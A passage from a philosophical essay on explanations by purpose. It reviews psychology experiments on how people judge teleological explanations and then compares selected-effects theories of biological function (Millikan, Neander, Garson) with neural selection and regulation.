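It is puzzling that people should care whether the process was general. If an echo led Sally to enlarge her caves, it did so whether or not such things happen elsewhere. Lombrozo and Carey admit that their two conditions look like an untidy pair chosen to fit the results, and they propose a hypothesis, Explanation for Export, from which both would follow.

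According to one hypothesis, the psychological function of explanation is to pick out "exportable" information, which people can use to predict or change what happens in new cases. For example, learning about a fire after it has burned down a forest won't save that forest, but it may help us protect others.

To change what happens, we need to know what causes it. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but holding up the needle won't prevent the storm. If explanations are to help us intervene, they must cite causes, so an effect can explain a feature only if it helped to cause the feature. This requirement is the causal condition, and it excludes Sally's accident.

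Any event has too many causes to mention, so a useful explanation cites those that help predict similar events. A forest fire needs oxygen, but when an unattended campfire starts one, we blame the campfire. Oxygen is present in every forest, so it doesn't help predict which one will burn next. Unattended campfires are present only in some forests, fires tend to follow them, and they are common enough to be worth watching for.

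Whether a function is like the campfire or like the oxygen depends on the process. If we learn that a species has large eyes because they help it hunt in dim light, we can expect something similar in other animals that hunt at night, because selection regularly works this way. But we can predict very little from learning that echoes led to Sally's large caves without her knowledge, unless we also know that her visitors are choosy and that she copies whatever they like. People who read two earlier stories about Fred gained that sort of knowledge, which would explain why acceptance rose. This difference in what we can predict is the reason for the generality condition.

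According to Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, a related advantage of explanations by purpose is that they don't depend on details of mechanism. They borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone who recognises an object as an alarm clock can predict that pressing certain buttons will make it ring some hours later, without knowing anything about its circuits. The same prediction would hold for a clock built quite differently.

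The hypothesis is attractive, but Lombrozo and Carey devised it after seeing the results, so the results don't test it. A test would need to show whether the explanations people accept are the ones that improve their predictions, but participants in the five experiments made no predictions about new cases beyond rating a story's plausibility. The demand for generality could also have other sources. The philosopher Michael Strevens, for example, holds that an explanation should cite causes that made a difference, and he identifies them by making the causal account as general as possible. He doesn't base this on what is useful to the person explaining.

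Explanation for Export is also a claim about a function, and Lombrozo and Carey remark that it would amount to "a teleological explanation of explanation". By Wright's standard, it is warranted only if people explain things as they do because explaining them that way has helped them or their ancestors with prediction and control. The experiments concern which explanations people accept now, so they provide no evidence about that history.

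### "Because", "so that" and "for"

The teleological answers in all five experiments began with "because", and none mentioned a purpose. "Because larger caves produce audible echoes" can be read as a plain causal statement: large caves echo, so the tourists preferred them, so Sally enlarged the rest. If the students read it that way, they rejected it in the accident story simply because it was false, and the result is weak evidence about explanations by purpose. "So that they would echo" would have been a harder test, and many people might refuse to say that of the caves Sally enlarged unwittingly.

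The results of Experiment 2 suggest that not everyone read the answers so plainly. If they had, the 81% who agreed that the effect made a difference should have accepted it as an answer, but only 53% did. People often take "because" to convey more than a causal connection. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022) argue in *Inference from explanation* that a listener who hears "E because C" learns systematically more than that C caused E. They found that people also infer how normal the cause was.

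This suggests a rival to the generality condition. If a friend told us that Sally's caves are large because large caves echo, we would probably assume that Sally had the echoes in mind. Students may have rejected the answer in the unwitting stories because it gives this false impression, and accepted it for the lemurs because nobody in that story could have had anything in mind. Experiment 4 counts somewhat against this explanation, because it is less clear why the same students would become more willing to give a false impression after reading three times that Fred doesn't know why his gophers sell.

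In *Teleology beyond explanation*, Joo, Yousif and Knobe later ran a larger test that did use the words "so that". They recruited 800 adults online and registered their methods and analyses in advance. In one story, a manufacturer made some metal tubes as drinking straws, and then everyone in the town agreed to use them only as wind chimes. Other participants read the reverse, with wind chimes that became straws. Some participants rated, from 0 to 7, whether the tubes are the way they are "so that" they can make music in the wind. Across four artifacts of this kind, the average rating was 4.92 for the makers' original purpose and 3.09 for the new one.

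This supports the causal condition with wording that is plainly about purpose. It doesn't test the generality condition, because every artifact had an ordinary designer and none had an unwitting history. The average of 3.09 is not far below the middle of the scale, so some people must have been fairly tolerant of a purpose that can't have shaped the tubes.

When other participants rated what the tubes are "for", the preference reversed, with 4.36 for the new purpose and 3.88 for the original one. In further experiments, Joo and colleagues found that people were more willing to say that an artifact was "for" a new purpose if the town used it that way, if the town agreed that it should be used that way, or if it did the job well. In ordinary speech, then, "X is for Z" may describe how X is used now without implying anything about how X came to be as it is. The owner who recognises her teapot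 by its scratch could say that the scratch is for telling the pots apart, and many people would accept that, but they would be less likely to agree that the spout has a scratch so that she can tell the pots apart.

Rose and Nichols, in *Explanation by essence*, doubt that people understand explanations by purpose causally. They asked 150 adults to name the most important features of an artifact or an animal, such as a can opener or a raccoon, and then to explain those features in their own words. For artifacts, 79% of the answers gave only a purpose and none gave only a cause. Purposes were also more common than causes for animals. Rose and Nichols conclude that people connect a living thing's features with its essence by purpose rather than by cause.

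However, by a cause Rose and Nichols meant an underlying source that generates the features, such as DNA. On Wright's analysis, citing a purpose is another way of describing a thing's causal history. Rose and Nichols's account of toolmaking fits this analysis because it describes a design etiology, in which the maker's goal and the available materials shape a plan, and the plan shapes the tool. They also didn't tell participants that a can opener had got its shape by accident, so their results can't show whether people would still cite the purpose after learning that it had played no part in producing the shape.

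It is also uncertain how far this extends beyond American adults. Lombrozo and Carey recruited from Harvard and other selective universities. Liquin and Lombrozo, in *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*, cite research in which people in the United States explained biological traits and actions by purpose more often than people from a Quechua-speaking region of Peru did. Adults in some cultures without Western schooling often accept explanations of nature by purpose that scientists would reject. They may apply the same causal condition but hold different beliefs about how mountains and rain came about, or they may not apply the condition at all. Lombrozo and Carey leave the same question open for children. Until about age five, children seem to take little account of an artifact's history when they think about its function.

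No one appears to have published a direct replication of the five experiments, although Liquin and Lombrozo present the two conditions as an established finding. A replication would be cheap, and could use several hundred people, word the answers with "so that", and include features that humans had no part in producing.

Lombrozo and Carey's participants read the history of each feature just before they judged the explanation. But in ordinary life, someone who sees a strange beak on a bird or an unlabelled tool in a museum usually has only the thing itself to go by.

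## Do people check the history, or how well the form suits the function?

People who don't know a feature's history seldom withhold judgment about what it is for. A museum visitor who sees a long, thin beak may say it is for reaching into flowers without knowing anything about the bird's ancestors. If people want the function to have helped cause the feature, as Lombrozo and Carey found, she must be guessing at the history from what she can see.

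People rate explanations by purpose highly even when nobody has told them any history. In *Goals Affect the Perceived Quality of Explanations*, Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo described invented organisms and artifacts to 412 adults. One was the glenta, a microorganism whose light-seeking receptors steer it to the ocean's surface by day, where it replenishes its oxygen. The description left out how glentas came to behave like this. Participants with no other task in mind rated explanations by purpose, such as that rising helps the glenta replenish its oxygen, at an average of 7.22 on a scale from 1 to 9.

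### The aye-aye's finger

Liquin and Lombrozo propose that people judge explanations by purpose by structure-function fit, or how well a thing's form suits the proposed function. Their opening example is the aye-aye, a primate from Madagascar with a very long, thin middle finger. It taps along logs to find grubs and pulls them out with this finger. According to a Sakalava legend, it also creeps into houses through the thatch at night and uses the finger to cut a sleeper's aortic vein. Only catching grubs is part of the finger's real history, but a long, thin finger seems suited to either task.

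How well a form suits its function is much easier to assess than its history. We can immediately reject "animals grow fur because they need to smell things", because soft, dense hair is obviously no use for smelling. Liquin and Lombrozo cite research in which eighteen-month-old children noticed relations between form and function, and in which crows and some primates chose tools whose physical properties suited the job.

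Fit is also fairly good evidence of selection or design, since both tend to produce forms that suit demanding tasks and luck rarely does. But fit doesn't show which thing was adapted to the other. Noses and glasses fit each other because opticians shape the glasses, but they would fit just as well if noses had evolved to hold glasses up. Similarly, animals evolved to breathe oxygen that was already in the atmosphere, but the fit makes it tempting to say that "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Fit can also be copied, as when a network trained to imitate human writing produces a sentence that suits some human writer's purpose.

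Liquin and Lombrozo therefore call fit a "defeasible" cue: it supports an explanation until other knowledge overrides it. Earthworm tunnels aerate the soil well, which might suggest that worms dig for that purpose, but someone who knows that they dig to find food and avoid the sun will regard the aeration as a side effect. Knowledge can also lead people to accept an explanation that seems to fit badly. It isn't obvious how fanning out his feathers would help a peacock mate, but people may accept that he does it for that purpose once they know how the display spread among his ancestors.

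### Large paws on rocky ground

Liquin and Lombrozo tested the proposal in five experiments with American adults recruited online. The published paper gives 852 participants, which is the sum of the five samples, while the online abstract gives 843. The early experiments relied on the indirect prediction that if people judge an explanation by fit, they should care less about the details of the mechanism once they know the function.

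In Experiment 1, each of 201 participants rated one explanation of a feature of an invented animal, such as the large paws of "yugrens". The shortest version attributed the paws only to evolution by natural selection. A longer one added that yugrens once varied in paw size and that those with larger paws were more likely to reproduce. The longest also explained that paw size is partly inherited, so large paws became more common. Half of the explanations also included a function, such as better balance on rocky ground. Participants found explanations without a function clearly more satisfying when they gave more detail about the mechanism. The effect of detail was weaker and not statistically significant when the explanation included a function.

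But the explanations with a function averaged nearly 6 out of 7, so more detail could hardly have raised their ratings. Experiment 2 avoided this problem by having 178 people compare two explanations on a scale from −3 to 3, where positive numbers meant they preferred the more detailed one. The preference for detail was 1.80 points weaker when both explanations named a function than when neither did. Adding a sentence about gradual change in the population to both explanations had no significant effect, so extra information alone doesn't explain the result.

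Some participants in Experiment 2 read only that the feature "serves an important function", without learning which. This also weakened the preference for detail, by 1.09 points. The result is hard to reconcile with the proposal, because nobody can judge how well thick fur suits an unnamed function. Participants may have guessed a function, such as keeping warm, or being told that there was one may have been enough.

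Another objection is that a function already implies natural selection, so further details about selection would be redundant. In a supplementary experiment, Liquin and Lombrozo replaced the evolutionary history with an account of the genes and proteins that make the paws grow large, which a function doesn't imply. The average preference for the more detailed explanation still fell from 0.92 to 0.02 when both explanations named a function. This answers the objection well, but it doesn't yet show that people were judging fit.

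Experiment 3 measured fit directly. Some of its 161 participants read about functions that suited the features, and others about functions that didn't, such as large paws for detecting when predators are nearby. After comparing two explanations, they rated how well each feature fitted its function. They also rated whether the feature was good to have, whether the function was good to be able to do, and how important the function was for survival, reproduction and attracting mates. Fit predicted their preferences best, with a correlation of 0.48. The next best predictors were the goodness of the feature and the function's importance for reproduction, both at 0.35.

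Fit's lead over goodness of the feature is not very secure. When Liquin and Lombrozo drew 1,000 new samples from their own data, fit was consistently the better predictor in only 66% of them. Fit also explained just 23% of the variation in people's preferences, so other considerations must matter a good deal.

In Experiment 4, 141 people judged explanations of nonsense features. Yugrens had "gleebling loozoids", which were better for balancing on rocky ground. Ratings of fit still predicted preferences better than the alternatives did, although nobody could know what a loozoid was. Liquin and Lombrozo suggest that each participant imagined a suitable body part, and the ratings did vary from person to person with no common pattern. But people rated fit after judging the explanation and had no form to examine, so they may have given high fit ratings to explanations they already liked.

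Liquin and Lombrozo argue against this possibility. They point out that toddlers and crows can judge simple kinds of fit without evaluating explanations, so fit judgments seem unlikely to depend on explanation judgments. That makes it plausible that adults assess fit separately, but it doesn't show that they did so for loozoids.

A more general limitation is that the first four experiments asked participants to assume that the explanations were true. The ratings therefore show how satisfying people found an explanation, which can depend on things that have no bearing on whether it is true. In the experiment with the glentas, participants who expected to make predictions from what things need or are for gave explanations by purpose an average rating of 7.49, compared with 6.57 among those who expected to use inner parts and processes. Vasilyeva and colleagues found a similar effect when they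 asked another 496 people to imagine working as a museum director's assistant. In a short task at the end, people's goals had no detectable effect on how *probable* they thought an explanation was, though they may no longer have had those goals in mind.

### Fit and false explanations

In Experiment 5, 171 participants judged 100 one-sentence explanations true or false. Thirty were unwarranted explanations by purpose, including the one about trees and oxygen, and the others were true and false explanations for comparison. Some participants had 4.2 seconds for each sentence and the rest had as long as they liked. Afterwards, everyone rated the fit between the two things that each unwarranted explanation connected.

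Participants accepted 52% of the unwarranted explanations and were more likely to accept those with a better fit. Each extra point of fit on the seven-point scale multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.6 under time pressure and 2.1 without it. For an explanation with a 50% chance of being accepted, one more point would raise that chance to about 62% under time pressure or 67% without it. (Liquin and Lombrozo report these as increases of 163% and 206% in probability, but the figures are ratios of odds.) Liquin and Lombrozo found no sign that fit mattered less for non-living nature than for living things.

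This is the best evidence that people use fit to decide what to believe. Kelemen holds that people explain things by purpose by default, and that they fall back on this when they have no time to reflect. A default doesn't explain why some false purposes are more tempting than others, but differences in fit could.

However, the experiment only partly reproduced Kelemen's findings. Hurried participants accepted more of the unwarranted explanations, but they also made mistakes on 20% of the comparison sentences, compared with 10% for unhurried participants. Time pressure seems to have made them worse at the whole task rather than especially prone to seeing purposes.

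Fit mattered more to people who had plenty of time, which is surprising. If people first look at fit and then correct themselves by recalling the history, fit should have mattered less with more time. Liquin and Lombrozo suggest that hurried answers may contain more random error, or that judging fit may take some effort. Many participants may also have had no better knowledge to draw on. For example, Earth's ozone layer is well suited to blocking ultraviolet light, and someone who has never learned how it formed won't find out by thinking longer.

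Participants who agreed that "Nature is a powerful being", or that God designed the traits of living things, accepted more of the unwarranted explanations. If God had given trees their properties for the benefit of animals, the explanation about oxygen would be correct. A person who believes this may be wrong about what happened, but not about what an explanation by purpose requires.

### History as the claim, fit as the evidence

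The two sets of findings are compatible if an explanation by purpose includes a claim about history and people use fit as evidence for that claim. Bank clerks judge signatures in a similar way. A signature on a cheque is genuine only if the account holder wrote it, but the clerk didn't see it being signed, so he compares it with a specimen. If he then learns that someone else forged it, he will reject it even if it matches the specimen perfectly.

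If good fit were enough, people would still accept a well-fitting explanation after learning that the function had played no part in producing the feature. Lombrozo and Carey's stories about accidents came close to testing this. Large caves echo equally well whether Sally enlarged them for the echoes or by mistake, yet people generally rejected such explanations when the effect had played no part in producing the feature. The metal tubes in Joo and colleagues' first experiment were also the same in both versions, and the makers' original purpose did better as an explanation than the town's new one.

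Both results count against the idea that fit is enough, but neither study measured fit or varied it separately from history. People also didn't reject the new purpose outright, perhaps because it fitted the tubes well or because the whole town had adopted it.

A better experiment would include tubes that chime beautifully and tubes that barely clink, and would tell participants whether the makers intended wind chimes or straws. If fit is only evidence about history, then among tubes made as straws, participants should accept "they exist to chime" no more readily for the beautiful tubes than for the dull ones. If fit also has some weight of its own, they should accept it more readily for the beautiful ones. If only fit matters, they should accept it equally readily for the beautiful tubes whatever the makers intended. Liquin and Lombrozo leave open when and how people override fit.

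### What cars are for

"Cars are for driving" states a purpose without explaining anything. In *Teleological generics*, Korman and Khemlani study sentences like this. A generic is a statement about a kind of thing in general. It allows exceptions, so a car that won't start doesn't make the sentence false. "Cars are for parking" sounds wrong, even though people park their cars about as often as they drive them.

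Korman and Khemlani paired each of 22 artifacts and body parts with its main purpose and with another activity. Participants rated how true it was that the thing was *for* each activity, from −3 to 3. The main purposes averaged 2.50 and the other activities −0.67. Separate groups rated how well the thing fitted each activity, from 1 to 7, and how true it was that the activity was "a consequence of" the thing, from −3 to 3.

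| Statement | "Are for" | Fit | "Is a consequence of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes are for seeing | 2.88 | 6.45 | 2.24 |
| Eyes are for blinking | 0.32 | 5.76 | 2.18 |
| Shoes are for wearing | 2.36 | 5.62 | −0.06 |
| Cars are for painting | −2.16 | 2.23 | −1.58 |

Participants thought that eyes suit blinking about as well as shoes suit wearing, but they were far more willing to say that shoes are for wearing than that eyes are for blinking. So people don't judge what a thing is for by fit alone.

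Korman and Khemlani argue that people accept such a statement when they regard the purpose as part of what it is to be a thing of that kind. This also makes the purpose a norm, so people agree that eyes are *supposed* to be for seeing and that all normal eyes are for seeing. They also agree that "eyes, by virtue of being eyes, are for seeing". Once a statistical model included people's ratings of sentences like this last one, their ratings of fit and consequences no longer helped predict which purposes they accepted.

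This is less decisive than it sounds, because "Eyes, by virtue of being eyes, are for seeing" contains the statement it is used to predict. A correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of ratings is therefore unsurprising. The study also did not properly test whether people consider history. Its question about consequences corresponds only to Wright's "consequence" clause, which blinking satisfies just as seeing does. The "because" clause separates the two, since eyes exist because they let animals see, but Korman and Khemlani did not ask participants about that.

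The theory doesn't explain where the norm comes from either. It could come from history, in which case a car that won't start is still for driving because its makers built it to be driven. But people could also learn the norm by watching what others do with cars.

In two further experiments, each with 768 adults, Joo and colleagues measured how much present use and other factors affect whether people agree that the tubes and similar objects are "for" a new purpose. On a scale from 0 to 7, agreement averaged 4.18 when everybody in the town used the objects in the new way and 2.96 when nobody did. It averaged 3.91 when the townspeople agreed that they *should* use them that way and 3.22 when they didn't. Even when nobody used the objects in the new way, average agreement was higher for those that did the new job well (3.83) than for those that did it badly (2.07).

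Objects that do a job well usually fit it well, but not always. A thick dictionary makes a good doorstop even though its alphabetised pages don't help hold the door. In their last experiment, Joo and colleagues told 800 adults about objects that had acquired some chemicals by accident. In one story, people setting off fireworks needed something for "pyrronifying" (turning bright yellow when burned) and tried some contaminated charcoal crayons. Agreement that such objects were for the new purpose rose from 1.46 to 3.19 if they succeeded at it. Agreement did not differ significantly according to whether the chemicals were the ones usually involved in that job.

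This doesn't show that fit never affects what people think a thing is for, because hidden chemicals and a made-up function are very different from the visible shape of an aye-aye's finger. Liquin and Lombrozo also told participants that a structure fits a function if it lends itself well to performing it, and by that definition the crayons that turned yellow fitted their new purpose whatever the reason. Still, the result makes sense if fit is mainly evidence about how a thing came to be as it is. Participants already knew that the chemicals had got in by accident, and they were judging only what the crayons were for.

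For artifacts, "so that" follows history much more closely than "for" does. Present use, agreement, success and original purpose all affect what people say an artifact is for. Value matters if it means that a thing does its job well, or that people ought to use it for that job, but there is less evidence that it matters whether the job itself is worth doing. In Liquin and Lombrozo's Experiment 3, how good it was to perform a function had a correlation of only 0.19 with people's preferences among explanations, though they didn't ask what the features were "for".

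The word "for" may also have two meanings. In Joo and colleagues' experiments, answers tended to cluster towards the two ends of the scale. Some people may have thought the question was about the original purpose and others about the current one, or they may all have treated it as a yes-or-no question and disagreed about the answer.

A herder who says that a mountain is for grazing goats may only be describing what the local people do there, but if she says that the mountain exists so that goats can graze on it, she is making a false claim about how mountains form. It is less clear what people would say about animal parts, which nobody designs or agrees to use in a new way. Joo and colleagues suggest asking about herons, whose wings evolved for flying but also help them to fish. If people say that the wings are also for fishing, then they will attribute a new purpose to a thing even when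 nobody intended it.

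## Which selection processes create functions?

On a selected-effects theory, whether a heron's wings are for fishing as well as flying depends on earlier herons. Fishing is one of the wings' functions if herons that fished with their wings left more offspring because of it, and this helped to preserve wings of the present shape. It isn't enough that herons now find their wings handy for fishing, even if people would say that the wings are for fishing.

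Selected-effects theories repair Wright's analysis by requiring that some process selected earlier instances of a trait because they had the effect in question. Garson (2012) says in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* that Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan reached this view independently in 1983 and 1984, in response to cases like Boorse's leaking hose. Zebra stripes are a popular example. The biologist Tim Caro and his colleagues argued in 2014 that stripes keep off biting flies. Stripes also entertain tourists on safari, but zebras didn't evolve them for that reason, as Garson (2016) points out in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*.

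Philosophers who accept that selection creates functions still disagree about which processes count as selection. The answer matters most for things that change within a lifetime, such as habits or connections in the brain, because natural selection works only across generations.

### Millikan's copies

Rain seems to satisfy Wright's clauses, even though filling rivers isn't its function. Rain fills the rivers, the water evaporates and forms clouds, and the clouds produce more rain, so each stage of the cycle happens partly because of what the same stage did last time.

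Millikan excludes such cycles by requiring copying. As Roloff (2023) explains in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks*, Millikan counts B as a copy of A if B resembles A in some respect because A caused it to, so that if A had been different in that respect, B would have been different too. A photocopy is a copy in this sense, since different marks on the original would have produced different marks on the photocopy. A person's left arm is not a copy of a parent's left arm, because the person would still have been born with two arms if both parents had lost their left arms in childhood. Genes are copies, and arms and hearts qualify indirectly, because copied genes build them and have the function of building them.

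Copying alone is not enough. The Earth returns each year to about the same place at about the same speed, and if it had been somewhere else last year, it would be somewhere else this year. Its position is therefore a copy of last year's in Millikan's sense. So she adds a comparison with things that lack the feature in question. A thing has a function F when:

1. some of its ancestors did F;
2. things with a certain feature did F more often than things without it, partly because the feature enabled those ancestors to do F; and
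3. this correlation helps to explain why the thing exists.

For the heart, F is pumping and the feature is a certain structure. Hearts with that structure pumped more often than hearts built differently, so the genes for it spread, and a particular heart today is one result. The Earth's orbit does not meet the condition because there were no competing Earths that moved differently.

Millikan wanted a single definition of function that would cover organs, tools, words and customs. Neander wanted only to capture what modern biologists mean by "function", and her definition refers specifically to natural selection. She holds that an organ's function is whatever organs of that type did that helped the animal's ancestors reproduce, and so led selection to favour the genes for that organ.

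Damaged organs motivate Neander's version. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, follows her in distinguishing two senses of "function". In the "minimal" sense, a kneecap's function is whatever its shape allows it to do, such as straightening the knee. If an accident crushes the kneecap, its shape allows something else, and in the minimal sense nothing has gone wrong. To say that the kneecap now *fails* at something, as a surgeon would, we need the second sense, which Neander and Millikan call proper function.

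### Why recent selection matters

Both versions, as first stated, leave open when the selection must have taken place. This causes problems with traits that have lost their old use, like the cave fish's cyst, and with traits that have acquired a new one. Feathers may have spread at first because they kept animals warm, long before any animal used them to fly. If any past selection is enough to give a trait a function, modern flight feathers have the function of insulating even if they have contributed nothing to warmth for millions of years.

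Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore restricts functions to the effects that explain why selection has maintained a trait recently. On this view, the cyst does not have the function of seeing, because blind fish in dark caves have gained nothing from sight for a long time. It's not clear how recent the selection must be. In later work, Neander and Alex Rosenberg avoid choosing a number of years by dividing a lineage wherever the selection pressures on it change. The sighted ancestors and the blind descendants then belong to different segments.

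Restricting functions to recent selection creates a problem, because selection can maintain a trait only if worse variants keep appearing for it to remove. If every bird in a species had had equally good flight feathers for thousands of generations, there would have been no recent selection for flight, so flight would not count as the feathers' function, even though they would be as useful as ever. Mutation produces worse variants all the time, so this is a problem more in principle than for real birds.

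### A heart that cannot pump

Some babies are born with hearts too malformed to pump properly. Such a heart still has the function of pumping, because it came from genes that spread when the hearts they built pumped blood. This history determines the heart's function, even if its present condition prevents it from performing that function. A thing can therefore have a function that it has never performed.

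The history also explains why we count the malformed organ as a heart, even though it may not look or behave much like one. The same kind of genes built it in roughly the same way as other hearts. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, says the same of a deaf ear, which still has the function of hearing, and of a word mispronounced so badly that nobody understands it. A thing can also fail to perform its function without being defective. Healthy lungs can't supply oxygen under water, because the conditions in which earlier lungs supplied it are missing.

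Millikan denies that "supposed to pump" is a value judgment. Her term "proper" comes from the Latin for "one's own" and sets a standard, but failing to meet it need not be bad. For example, a flu virus has parts that are supposed to get it into our cells, and it is good for us when they fail.

### Green balls and small balls

Elliott Sober illustrated a further distinction with a child's toy, a closed tube containing several shelves with holes in them. The holes get smaller from the top shelf to the bottom. The balls start at the top, and when a child shakes the tube, they fall through any holes that are large enough, so only the smallest balls reach the bottom. Balls of the same size also have the same colour, and the smallest are green. After enough shaking, the balls at the bottom are all green.

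There has been selection *of* green balls, since those are the balls that got through, but selection *for* smallness, because their size let them through and their colour made no difference. We can check this by separating the two properties. A small ball painted red will still fall to the bottom, and a large ball painted green will stay at the top.

Natural selection selected for pumping, but because hearts that pump also thud, it favoured thudding hearts too, just as the toy favours green balls. Millikan builds this distinction into her second condition by requiring that the feature help to *cause* the effect. Greenness is perfectly correlated with reaching the bottom but doesn't cause it. Similarly, showing that striped zebras leave more offspring would not be enough to show that stripes are for deterring flies. The biologist also needs evidence that flies avoid stripes, and that striped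 zebras do better for this reason and not because of something else they have in common.

The toy also raises a difficulty for selected-effects theories. There is selection for smallness in the tube, yet it would be odd to say that the function of the balls' smallness is to get them to the bottom. Tim Lewens calls processes like this "sorting". His example, which Garson discusses, is a beach where the current carries small pebbles to one end and leaves the large ones elsewhere. Lewens thinks the usual reasons for giving functions to the products of natural selection apply equally well to sorted pebbles, and he concludes that looking for a principled line between the two is a waste of time. Millikan draws the line by requiring copying, which the pebbles and balls don't undergo, so much depends on whether that requirement is reasonable.

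### Retention without copying

Garson thinks a selection process can create functions without copying. Suppose a rat tries running, jumping and pressing a lever, and learns to press the lever because doing so brings food. Many selected-effects theorists, including Millikan, agree that pressing the lever thereby acquires a function. For Millikan, this is because later presses are copies of earlier ones. But we could just as well say that the rat began with several dispositions and one outlasted the rest, without any copying.

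Copying is more clearly absent in the brain. A synapse, the junction where a neuron passes signals to another cell, can strengthen, weaken or disappear, but it has no offspring. Synapses do compete, though. In a normal cat, most neurons in one layer of the visual cortex respond to both eyes. In 1963, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel showed that covering one of a newborn kitten's eyes for a few months leaves most of these neurons responding only to the other eye, even after the covered eye is uncovered.

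Idle synapses disappear only when active ones drive them out. Lack of use alone isn't enough, since if both eyes are blind from birth, the neurons keep receiving connections from both. On Garson's view, a synapse that survives this competition acquires a new function, which is whatever it did that led the brain to keep it rather than its rival, in this case carrying visual information.

On Garson's generalized selected-effects theory, a function of a trait is an activity that caused the trait to reproduce more, or last longer, than others in a population. Anything with a function on the traditional theory keeps that function, and some things that persist without reproducing gain one.

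The argument for the theory is that it has the same advantages as the traditional one. Philosophers accept the traditional theory because it separates functions from lucky accidents, explains why a trait exists by citing one of its effects, and allows for malfunction. An account based on retention does all of this too. The surviving synapse carries visual information and uses energy, but only carrying information explains why it survived. If disease later stops it from carrying signals, it has malfunctioned. So if these are the reasons for accepting the traditional theory, Garson argues, its requirement of copying is arbitrary.

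People have been writing for only a few thousand years, too short a time for evolution to have given us a brain area for reading. Yet neuroscientists attribute a function in reading to the "visual word form area", a region involved in recognising written words. If learning to read involves competition among synapses, and some won because they helped to recognise words, then recognising words is their function in the same sense that pumping is the heart's. Garson says only that there is some evidence for such competition. Neuroscientists disagree about how common neural selection is, and many synapses form in other ways. Under Hebb's rule, for example, a connection between two neurons grows stronger when one frequently activates the other. Garson denies that this creates functions on its own, because a connection can strengthen without outcompeting anything.

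Millikan can reach the same conclusion about reading less directly. A chameleon on an unusual background may take on a skin pattern that no chameleon has had before. The mechanism that produced the pattern does have ancestors, and it has the function of matching the skin to its surroundings. The new pattern gets its function from that mechanism, so Millikan calls the pattern's function *derived*. Similarly, evolution gave us a mechanism for fitting the brain's connections to our circumstances, and the connections it produces derive their functions from it. Garson concedes that this account may work, as Roloff notes in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, but objects that it is needlessly roundabout.

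The direct route has some odd results. Evolution favoured the brain's reward system because it led animals to food and mates. In someone addicted to cocaine, neural selection may retain connections because they lead to cocaine. On Garson's theory, seeking cocaine is then a function of those connections, even though it defeats the purpose for which the reward system evolved. Harriet Fagerberg objects that one trait then has conflicting functions. Garson accepts this, but replies that the traditional theory has the same consequence whenever selection works at several levels. In water striders, for example, sexual aggression may help a male compete with other males in his group while making the whole group do worse against other groups. This seems a good reply, though it means that the question of what a trait's function is may have no single answer until we specify the selection process.

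Roloff's deeper objection is that reproduction and retention explain different things. Reproduction can make a rare trait common, whereas retention can only thin out what was already there. Retention also preserves an individual with nearly all its properties, so it explains why that individual still exists but not why it has one trait rather than another. Some of this is right. Garson himself doubts that natural selection explains why any particular zebra has stripes; he thinks it explains how common stripes are among zebras. On his view, then, natural selection explains a fact about a population, while neural selection explains why a particular synapse is still there. (Millikan thinks natural selection explains the particular case too, since a zebra whose ancestors had died of fly-borne disease would not exist.) The point about whole individuals is less damaging, because the balls in Sober's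 toy also fall through the holes with all their properties, including colour, and we can still say which property got them through.

### Do hard rocks have functions?

Lasting longer than others does not seem to be enough for a function. If it were, the hard rocks that outlast soft ones on a beach would have functions too, yet geologists don't think a hard rock is malfunctioning when it erodes.

Garson replied that selection requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, which scattered rocks don't do. Neander then asked him about rocks in a pile, which grind against one another when the waves come in, so that the hard ones help wear down the soft ones. Garson answered that in a proper population each member affects many others, not only its neighbours. We can measure this by dividing the number of pairs that affect each other by the number of possible pairs.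 In a pyramid of ten rocks, with rows of four, three, two and one, 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, which gives a score of 0.4. Garson suggested that a population might need a score well above 0.5.

This soon proved inadequate. Roloff points out that three rocks that all touch one another score 1. Brandon Conley proposed putting the rocks into a machine that shakes them until every rock has hit every other.

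Peter Schulte suggested that the rocks lack competition. If two hungry mice run for the same piece of food, the faster one benefits by taking it, and the same act harms the slower one. A hard rock that grinds down a soft one gains nothing and even wears down a little itself. Garson has adopted a version of this idea. His 2024 definition requires the members of a population to be of the same type and to affect one another's prospects by using a common resource in a way that makes it harder or easier for the others to use. Synapses can meet this condition. In a newborn rat, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre, but two weeks later only one does, so the neurons compete for a single place on each fibre. The rat's habits presumably meet the condition too, since time spent jumping can't be spent pressing the lever.

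The new clause excludes the rocks, but it is open to the charge that Garson brought against Millikan, because it needs a reason why the members must be of the same type. Dussault (2026), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition*, argues that the requirement either is arbitrary or, on a more principled reading, fails to exclude competition between different species, which also use up one another's resources. Dussault would restrict functions to "selection for service" instead.

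I would not conclude that copying was the right requirement after all.

Lifeless things can make copies too. Kenneth Schaffner imagines a machine that duplicates any ball bearing that falls into one of its gaps. Smooth bearings fall in more often, so they come to outnumber the rough ones, but this doesn't give smoothness a function. Millikan's theory needs a further restriction to deal with this case, just as Garson's does with the rocks.

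### Regulation

The bacterium *E. coli* swims by rotating thread-like flagella. When they turn one way, it moves in a straight line, and when they turn the other way, it tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. Proteins inside the cell respond to changes in the concentration of nutrients. If the concentration is falling, they reverse the rotation and the bacterium tumbles, but if it is rising, the bacterium keeps going. The bacterium therefore swims for longer at a stretch towards food than away from it.

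Some philosophers count the regulation of a bacterium's swimming as selection. On their view, selection is reinforcing some things and not others because of their effects, and copying and retention are only two ways of doing so. The bacterium's regulatory mechanism prolongs some movements and cuts others short depending on where they lead, so the purpose of the swimming is to reach food. Similarly, when blood sugar rises, the pancreas releases insulin, which makes muscle and fat cells take up more sugar and the liver produce less. A cell can also malfunction by responding in a way that the mechanism normally counteracts.

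Regulation in this sense requires a specialised mechanism within an organism that adjusts what other parts do. The view therefore does not cover everything that settles into a stable state. A marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, but no separate part of the bowl controls the marble. Rocks and crystals also lack such a mechanism.

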